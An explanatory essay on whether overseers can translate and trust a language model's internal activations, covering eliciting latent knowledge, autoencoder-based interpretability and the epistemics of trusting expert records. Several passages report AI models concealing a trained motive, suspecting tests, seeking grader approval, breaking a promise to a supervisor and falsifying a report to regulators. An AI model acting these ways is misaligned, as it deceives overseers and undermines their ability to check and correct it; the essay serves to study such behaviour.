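The rules of Go settle which groups of stones are safe, so researchers could show that KataGo misjudged rings of stones. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and no comparable rules settle what these mean. Anyone who proposes a translation of them can usually check it only against the model's behaviour. But the activations may carry information that the model's answers leave out, and overseers may need that information most when they cannot see for themselves what is happening.

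### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond in the vault, using machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner rates predicted footage, and the system chooses actions whose footage should get a high rating. But some series of actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place, and the owner would rate that footage highly too.

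A predictor that forecasts such footage correctly must have taken the tampering into account, so its activations should carry information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, an added part that reads the activations and answers questions in plain language. People can train it on simple cases where they know what happened, but they have to hope it will be as accurate in cases that nobody can follow.

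Training could produce a *direct translator*, which uses the activations to work out where the diamond is and then answers in human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. Training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what the footage will look like and gives the answer a person watching it would give. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

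| Camera shows | In the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal | No diamond | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond | No diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people cannot label that row correctly, because a case belongs there only if it fools them. Both reporters match every correct label, so training that rewards accurate answers does not favour the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training will favour the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and a trick fools them in five. The simulator will match all 1,000 labels, while the translator will seem to make five errors.

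Staged thefts would only partly help. The people who staged them would know the right labels, but a reporter that simulated someone equally well informed would also match those labels. That reporter would still fail when the predictor found a trick that nobody had thought of. Yoshua Bengio discusses the same difficulty in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. People can only give a model examples of things they observe, but they may ask it about things they don't observe.

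One proposed remedy is to reward reporters during training when their answers vary. The translator's answers vary more than the simulator's because they distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter earns the reward by varying its behaviour at random.

### What a mapping throws away

*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Even a perfect mapping would lose information. In an earlier example from Christiano, an AI represents which bacteria live where, while its overseer has only the concept "sick" and finds that sickness comes and goes unpredictably. The mapping has to merge many arrangements of bacteria into "Alice is sick" or "Alice is well". If the overseer had no concept of sickness either, Alice's coughing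 would look like random noise.

To extend the example, suppose the model predicts that seven of the ten people who drink from a certain well will get sick. An honest translator could report this prediction but could not explain the cause in the overseer's terms. If the overseer asked whether the water was clear and tasted good, the true answer would be yes.

Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem but became more optimistic. He argued that events people cannot understand do harm only through consequences that people can understand. He imagined tiny machines that slightly bias people's brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. The overseer could not describe the machines, and each change in the brain would look random. But a model that used the machines this way would have to represent their overall effect, so an honest translator could report that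 the changes favoured paperclips. This is somewhat reassuring, but the overseer still has to think to ask about paperclips.

### Finding an interpretation that fits

An honest reporter must also interpret the model's activations correctly. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels, so it could settle on any interpretation of the activations that makes those answers true. It might even interpret activations that track eggs as representing diamonds.

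Suppose a layer of a language model has 16,384 activations, as many as the AlphaZero layer, and treat each one as simply high or low. If none of them were related to diamonds, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten yes-or-no labels, so about 16 would match all ten by luck. With 30 labels, even one lucky match would be very unlikely, though a reporter that combines activations has many more chances to find one. Enough labels will eventually rule out accidental matches, but they will not rule out reading "diamond" as "what a person watching would take for a diamond", because that reading fits every label and its fit is not accidental.

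Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found both kinds of misreading in real models in 2023. They tested a method that looks for truth in a model's activations without labels, by searching for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the prompts, the method tended to detect which word had been added, and when they added a character's opinion, it tended to detect that opinion.

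Researchers can narrow the choice by studying how the activations work as well as which answers they match. One suggestion is to train the reporter on findings from interpretability research and to trace each concept from when it first appears in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers avoiding translation by looking for cases in which the predictor expects to see the diamond for an unusual reason. This method could flag a theft without describing what the thief did, though it might also flag harmless novelties.

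### Shared concepts or alien ones

Translation would be easier if capable models ended up with roughly human concepts. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, they should, because basic features of the world lead almost any learner to the same concepts.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing models with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which items different models treat as similar. More capable language models agreed better with image models, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues worked with models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers. They trained a system to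 translate one model's lists into another's without showing it any passage encoded by both models. In the best cases, the translated lists had a similarity of 0.92 to the second model's own lists, where 1 is a perfect match.

These results show that different models organise information in similar ways, but not that people organise it that way too, since models trained on much the same text could share a concept that no person has.

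Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that AI systems could have such concepts. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic, and identifies a single crucial factor, present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which people could name. But it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category they have, so that they would struggle even to work out what sort of thing it was.

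Davidson would have doubted that anything so untranslatable could count as a concept. Cappelen and Dever answer that people could recognise that a system was sorting things into categories even if they had no matching category themselves. The usual methods of translation also start from a speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have. People could still relate the alien concept to a familiar one that resembles it or covers part of it, or they could give the alien concept a name and learn to use it.

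This argument shows that alien concepts are possible, but not that current models have them. The chess network's deeper layers showed little trace of human concepts, which is only weak evidence that some current models have alien ones.

Whether advanced AI systems will use human concepts probably depends on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects them to keep human concepts for everyday things such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. Alien concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, where people have replaced many of their own concepts since the ancient Greeks, and in specialised tasks for which nobody has yet needed any concepts. If this is right, overseers will find a model's concepts hardest to translate in the fields where they most need its help.

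### Features and their labels

*The Story So Far*, a blog post about methods for understanding AI models, describes how researchers gave up hope of finding "One True Technique". One widely used method is the *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The extra network is trained to rebuild the activations accurately from as few features as possible, not to find features that people can understand, so somebody has to label them afterwards.

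*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys how researchers describe the features inside language models. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text.

A label can pass that test and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the test cannot distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. Suppose a feature responds to formal English, and nearly all the formal passages in the sample are legal contracts. The label "legal contracts" will predict the feature's responses well in that sample but fail on a contract written in slang.

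In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tested the procedure on language models with random weights instead of trained ones. They ran sparse autoencoders on the activations, then labelled and scored the features automatically. The scores were similar to those for trained models. The features had some meaning, since even a random network responds differently to different words. But a good score evidently does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

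Altering the supposed concept and watching what the model does is more informative. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment from 2025 as their benchmark. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first feature had stood for cattle ranching, the swap should have had a different effect.

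Even this test has a limit, because the features came from a simplified network that imitates the original model. But the changed answer came from the original model, so the test would probably have revealed a poor imitation. The larger drawback is that analyzing each prompt this way takes a great deal of human work.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training a model to produce the explanations directly, which takes fewer resources. The training examples come from existing explanation methods, so the model may also learn those methods' mistakes, just as a reporter may learn the mistakes of the people who label its cases.

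### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. Its *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model being studied.

1. The *verbalizer* receives the model's activations at one point in a text and writes a short description of them.
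2. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The reconstructions eventually captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models, whereas always guessing the average would capture none.

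A false description can still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify a state without explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "tigers" when the activations represented lions, and "lions" when they represented tigers. The reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly. Comparing the original activations with the rebuilt ones would not reveal the error, just as comparing the four translations of 1857 could not reveal a mistake that all the translators shared.

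Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the copies were probably not passing information through odd wording. But these tests would not expose the swapped lions and tigers, because the French description would still name the wrong animal.

The descriptions make sense largely because of an initial training step. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read various passages, then trained both copies on the answers before training them together. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

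Many descriptions still contain falsehoods. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. With Claude Opus 4.6, the passages supported about 64 percent of claims about their themes, 28 percent of claims about particular people or things, and 24 percent of claims about other details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also reports that further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Anyone can catch these errors by reading the passage, but a claim about what the model plans or suspects is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on broad themes than on single claims, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

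In the summer of 2026, other researchers tested how much the starting descriptions matter. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had Claude write implausible descriptions for the first stage of training. The resulting NLA captured 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for an NLA that started from sensible descriptions. But only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent of the second's. Both figures are far lower than for Claude Opus 4.6, so a larger model may do better.

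Training did remove some nonsense. In another run, the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared within the first 12 percent of joint training. The sentence was the same for every passage, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart. A false description can help if it varies with the passage. The implausible descriptions usually got the passage's last word right, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction.

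### Changing a description to change the model

The reconstructor turns words into activations, so researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

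That result might mean only that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference to the model's activations, it gave more odd numbers. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the model must have connected the penalty with its choice.

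Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the altered activations act like an extra instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. Both readings predict more odd numbers, so although the experiment shows that the activations affect the choice, it doesn't show whether "belief" is the right word for them. The result is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour and the effect did not seem to appear in the public version of the model.

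### A planted motive

Researchers can also hide a known answer inside a model and see whether a method finds it. In one test, they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal its reason. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models.

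Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the model's training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

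This is a clear improvement, but the agents still missed the motive about six times in seven, so finding nothing in an unfamiliar model would be weak evidence that it had no hidden motive. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, which may have helped agents with an NLA.

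It is unclear why the descriptions mentioned the secret. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It may have mentioned the study because of its own training, even if the activations it received did not represent the study. Researchers could test this by giving activations from an unaltered Claude Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer mentioned the study just as often, the original descriptions would still have revealed something the altered model had learned, but not what that model was representing at that moment.

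*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a verbalizer to the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. This is another case in which researchers can know the answer, because they know what the training taught. The method works only if subtracting one set of activations from another also subtracts their meanings, so the first experiment tests that assumption.

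Sometimes a model's own writing provides the known answer. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model expressed it. The researchers sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of words long, but even descriptions from right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

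According to Anthropic, the NLA's descriptions also indicated that the model suspected that it was being tested, without writing this down, on 26 percent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the figure. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark. A better test would compare prompts that look equally artificial, some of which give the model good reason to think that the task is real.

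The most convincing success involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model switched languages, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which were evidence independent of the NLA.

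### New words for a model's concepts

Labels and descriptions both force a model's concepts into existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words, because a machine's concept may overlap with a human concept without matching it. People also coin words when existing ones are inadequate. For example, "doomscrolling" replaced a phrase that was tedious to repeat.

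In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the concept they want. A user can then put the word in a request to get, for example, a flattering answer or one of a certain length. The researchers also ask the model to define the word.

In one case, the examples were incorrect answers, and the model's definition began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers had chosen the examples, so they could judge the definition. It is fluent and close, but not right, because an answer such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" is complete and coherent but still incorrect.

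To test a definition, Hewitt and colleagues use it in place of the new word and see whether the model still behaves as the concept requires. This can expose a definition that sounds right but does not work, but it cannot show that a definition means the same to people as it does to the model. Some definitions contained what the researchers call *machine-only synonyms*, words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. For example, if asking for a "velvet" answer reliably produced a short one, "velvet" would pass the test, but an overseer could not learn from it that the concept was brevity.

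Catching such a mistranslation requires testing the definition on people. They could read it and predict which of several new answers the word would produce, as Kim and colleagues proposed for chess concepts. If they did no better than chance while the model followed the definition faithfully, the definition would work only for the model.

### Concept frustration

When people lack a concept, they may also misjudge how the concepts they have relate to each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who thinks the earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that getting closer to one Pole always means getting farther from the other. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two distances now seem inconsistent.

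The researchers express this as a rule about signs. One distance usually grows as the other shrinks, so their direct relation is negative. Depth has a negative relation with each distance, and two negatives make a positive, so the indirect relation between the distances, through depth, is positive. Frustration occurs when the direct and indirect relations have opposite signs. It suggests that the two known concepts give an incomplete picture, though it is not a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all have correlations of −0.4 with one another.

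To look for frustration, Parisini and colleagues train one model that must make its decisions using only concepts that people have named. They then compare those concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without human labels. Their measure gives most weight to directions that would change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. They use it instead of the ordinary angle between two directions in the activations because many directions have nothing to do with the decision.

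In 50 simulations of each kind of world, frustration by this measure was higher on a round earth than on a flat one, while the ordinary angle did not distinguish them. In another 600 simulated datasets, frustration made the model with only human concepts less accurate. An unrestricted model did about as well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the known relations or reinforced them, so frustration had not simply made the task harder.

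The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Headlines with more positive sentiment tend to have less negative sentiment, but emotionally intense headlines tend to have more of both. The second was to distinguish gulls from terns in photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but birds with a solid wing pattern are more likely to have white upperparts and less likely to have a gull-like shape. In each task, frustration between the first two concepts fell when the researchers added the third to the model's list.

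This evidence is weak. The *p*-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The ten comparisons behind each result came from ten overlapping splits of the same data, and with the standard method any two splits share eight-ninths of their training examples. The comparisons were therefore not independent, so the *p*-value understates the uncertainty.

The researchers also knew which concept was missing, because they had left it out. With an unfamiliar model, a high frustration score would be a reason to look for a missing concept, but someone would still have to identify it. The score could also be high because the model had learned one of the human concepts badly. For example, if it had learned to recognise "white upperparts" by the pale sky behind the bird, that concept would have the wrong relations with the others, and the remedy would be to correct it rather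 than add a new one.

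## How far a good record supports claims that cannot be checked

Researchers could confirm why an early version of Claude answered in Russian because they could search its training data. Overseers will never examine most of a capable model's claims that closely. They will check some and must then decide whether to believe the rest, including claims that nobody has the time or the concepts to test.

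People face a smaller version of this problem when they choose between experts in a subject they don't know. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

Some of the evidence novices use to judge experts is worth less when the expert is a language model. Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. But he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching, and language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. Bias is also a problem, because the companies that sell AI models run many of the tests on them. In a study Goldman cites, 5 percent of company-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38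 percent of nonprofit-sponsored ones. Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence.

### Claims that become checkable later

Goldman argues that novices can judge a record in a subject they do not understand because a claim can be *esoteric*, or beyond a novice's power to assess, at one time and *exoteric*, or open to anyone to assess, at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can only guess whether it is true, but anyone in the streets of Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else can follow it. Hydrophones later let biologists check the whaling captains' claim about whales under the ice in a similar way.

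A correct prediction counts for more when there were many ways to be wrong. A guess at a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, while a guess at the date of an event in a given year will be right about one time in 365. Overseers could therefore ask a model for specific, dated predictions, such as the result of an experiment not yet run, and keep them sealed until they can be checked against the result.

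This will not work for every claim. A decision may be due long before the answer is known, and some answers are never known. If a model advises against a plan and people take the advice, they will not find out what the plan would have done.

### What a test does to a long list of claims

Even a fairly accurate test can pass more false claims than true ones. Suppose overseers have 2,000 claims, of which 5 percent are true, and a test that passes 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. The test passes 80 of the 100 true claims and 95 of the 1,900 false ones, so only 46 percent of the claims that pass are true.

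The share of passing claims that are true depends heavily on how many claims were true to begin with. If half of the 2,000 are true, 800 true claims and 50 false ones pass, so 94 percent of the passing claims are true. Tu Youyou's group had an unpromising list, since it got one drug from about 2,000 recipes. Overseers may know what share of a model's arithmetic claims are true before testing, but have little idea of the share for its claims about new physics.

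A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it passes 64 of the 80 true claims and about 5 of the 95 false ones, which raises the share of true claims among those that pass to 93 percent. A test that makes exactly the same errors as the first would pass all 175 claims again and leave that share unchanged.

Goldman proves the same point about people. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second agrees. The novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

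chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

In the example, an independent test has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 16:19 after one test and 256:19 after two. A follower who believes whatever a guru believes has a ratio of 1, and so does one who copies the guru 40 percent of the time regardless of whether the guru is right, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

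Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general. It does seem to need a qualification. A waiting room full of loyal patients may give a novice some evidence that a doctor is good, even if none of the patients knows any medicine, because patients tend to leave doctors who fail them.

Asking ten copies of one model is much like asking ten followers. Models from different companies should be more independent, but they have learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Overseers can measure this overlap by finding questions that one model gets wrong and seeing how often another gives the same wrong answer. If the second model accepts 80 percent of the true claims that passed the first test and 40 percent of the false ones, the share of true claims rises from 46 percent before its check to only 63 percent among the claims it accepts.

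A mistranslation can make the calculation wrong even when the tests are independent. Suppose a model has learned to call a chemical plant "safe" when the plant will pass inspection, but people take the word in its ordinary sense. Every inspector will confirm the model's claim. The last column of the table assumes that 100 of the 1,900 false claims become true statements when mistranslated this way, so they pass each test as often as true claims do.

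| Tests passed | Independent errors | Identical errors | Independent errors, 100 mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% true | 5% true | 5% true |
| One | 46% | 46% | 32% |
| Two | 93% | 46% | 48% |
| Three | 99.5% | 46% | 49.9% |

Further tests in the last column remove nearly all the ordinary false claims, but the share of remaining claims that are true never rises above half. Overseers who looked only at how consistently the claims passed would see nothing wrong. Mistranslation can also turn true claims into false statements, which even good tests will then reject. More tests of the translated claims cannot fix either error, so overseers need a better translation or an outcome check that does not depend on one, such as whether people at the plant get hurt.

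### From the checked claims to the rest

If overseers check 100 claims from a list at random and all are right, they can be fairly confident that less than 3 percent of the list is wrong. If 3 percent were wrong, they would find no errors in 100 claims only about one time in twenty.

But overseers cannot check a random sample of a model's claims if some of those claims are uncheckable. They will check the ones they can, and a good result will support the others only if there is reason to think that the model arrives at both in the same way. Eclipse predictions meet this condition because astronomers use the same calculations for 2130 as for next year. Whether a model's claims meet it depends on what its training has taught it to do.

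### Working and pleasing

People who used a traditional practice often found out whether it worked. A navigator who misread the waves might miss the island, and a farmer who planted at the wrong time could lose the crop. But this feedback was patchy. Healers who used *Aristolochia* did not discover the kidney damage it caused, which took years to appear, and a treatment can survive because patients feel grateful for it. Still, a tradition that mainly served to find islands or grow potatoes had to do so reasonably well.

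Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automated one, scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where the grader can tell good work from bad, good work scores well and bad work doesn't, so a model that had learned to get high scores would behave just like one that had learned to do what its developers intended.

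*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demanded honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

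Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 9 percent is the striking figure. The model could keep its word, and it nearly always did once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents had described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

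Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. Across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader's preference, whether the conflicting preference came from its users, the company's leaders or an invented European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. To validate the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority and tried to identify that authority from the models' behaviour. They mostly succeeded, but a model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests.

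The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it does not show how often the o3 that people used would have broken a promise. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the "grader" their documents describe may not match the concept inside the model. They suggest that larger models may have concepts that are easier to match, but that much more reinforcement learning could give a model concepts that ordinary documents cannot express. They had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model might mean only that the documents had failed.

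Their result shows why a long record of correct answers may be weak evidence about claims that cannot be checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model either reports what it has worked out to be true or gives whatever answer will win approval, and that overseers think these equally likely. Either kind of model is right on 99 percent of checkable questions. On uncheckable questions, the truthful model is right 95 percent of the time and the approval-seeking one 60 percent, so overseers should expect 77.5 percent accuracy, the average of the two. Ten thousand more correct answers to checkable questions would not change that estimate, because both kinds of model are equally likely to give them.

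The whalers also had a stake in the answer, but biologists could test their claim about where the missing whales were. With a model, overseers need questions where the true answer differs from the one that would win approval. They could include some questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they already know. This will fail if the model detects the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a test and gave the answer they expected the evaluators to want.

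### Conditions that nobody tested

Models that are not sycophantic can also go wrong when people use them in conditions unlike those of the tests. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains that training can produce many networks that score equally well in tests but behave very differently in use. A developer cannot tell from the test scores which of these networks they have. Rare events make this worse, because some fields have so many kinds of them that even a large test will include only a few.

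*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of face recognition, which can work well for years and then misidentify people wearing surgical masks. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. The software had always worked on the older rocket, which flew a different path, but on Ariane 5 it tried to store a figure for horizontal velocity that was too large for a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767.

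Human traditions have the same weakness, as Andean farmers may find if the climate changes. But the conditions a tradition depends on usually change over decades, while a company can give a model a new job in an afternoon. A model may also meet opponents who search for its mistakes, as KataGo did when researchers trained a program that exploited its blind spot for rings of stones.

### What overseers can do with a model

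Overseers have some advantages over the people who tested traditional knowledge. One is that they can copy a model, alter the copies and compare them. For the quotation marks and other coding habits, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each of four versions of o3. Nobody could have copied Harry Brower to test whether he would say different things about whales if he believed the whaling commission rewarded high counts rather than low ones.

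Asking a model the same question again can expose random errors. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5 percent of the time, at random, the majority of three separate answers will be wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. For the same reason, Durán proposes rerunning an algorithm after a serious error. If the identical error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. But a majority vote gives no protection against a systematic error, because every run will give the same wrong answer.

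Overseers can also ask a model as many questions as they like. Few people could have taken a proper test of the dilep, the Marshallese wave path, but a model can answer thousands of questions overnight, in random order, without getting tired or learning from one session what the next will ask.

A model's training leaves a better record than most traditions do. Historians still argue over whether farmers or kings organised irrigation in Bali, but a developer can look up which answers earned a reward. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) similarly distinguishes the procedure for training a network, which students can write in a first course, from the trained network, whose workings nobody can survey. Overseers who know what training rewarded still cannot tell from that what the model learned, as the o3 results make clear, but they do know which shortcuts to look for.

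Researchers can look for some of these shortcuts inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the activity helped cause the behaviour. No one could examine a navigator's concepts this way. Researchers still have to interpret what they find in a model, with all the difficulties of labelling its concepts.

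Models have also learned human language. Quine's linguist had to start with no translation, whereas an overseer can ask a model to define a word, give examples and explain a mistake. Because of this shared language, a model's concepts are much more likely to overlap partly with ours than to be completely unfamiliar. The shared language also makes mistranslations easier to miss. The linguist knew that "gavagai" needed interpreting, but an overseer who reads "the plant is safe" may not realise that it needs interpreting too.

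### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a good record can justify relying on a process that no person understands. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know everything about it that matters for justifying its results, and *essentially* opaque if that person could not possibly know all of this. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because the calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

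Humphreys did not rule out trusting such processes. He left open whether someone who uses an instrument has to know how it works, and in an earlier book, which Durán quotes, he wrote that computational science must give up insisting on transparency. Durán also reports a 2020 talk in which Humphreys objected to counting successes alone. He argued that a single very serious error can be reason enough to stop treating an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly affects the success rate.

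For example, a hypothetical system that fails once in 10,000 uses, at a cost of $1 million per failure, loses an average of $100 per use. Another that fails once in 100 uses, at a cost of $1,000 per failure, loses $10. The first system has a much better record, but relying on it costs ten times as much. Testers could also easily miss its fault, because there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 trials would contain no failures.

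Durán defends reliance on opaque algorithms but thinks a high success rate is not enough, and that people should also ask whether an algorithm uses sound scientific concepts and whether other researchers have examined and debated it. He describes a network that seemed to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. It matched facial traits in one set of photographs to those in another and used no theory of crime. Its excellent record gave no good reason to believe its classification of a stranger.

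Koskinen takes a stricter view in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists often depend on work they cannot check, but the colleagues who did that work can take responsibility for it. An AI system cannot, and perhaps nobody understands everything it has learned, so scientists who rely on it do so blindly. In reply, *Of opaque oracles* argues that scientists using AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, need only good evidence, gathered by trustworthy people, that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. This seems right for proteins, because laboratories can measure their shapes and compare them with the predictions, but it helps much less with claims that nobody can check.

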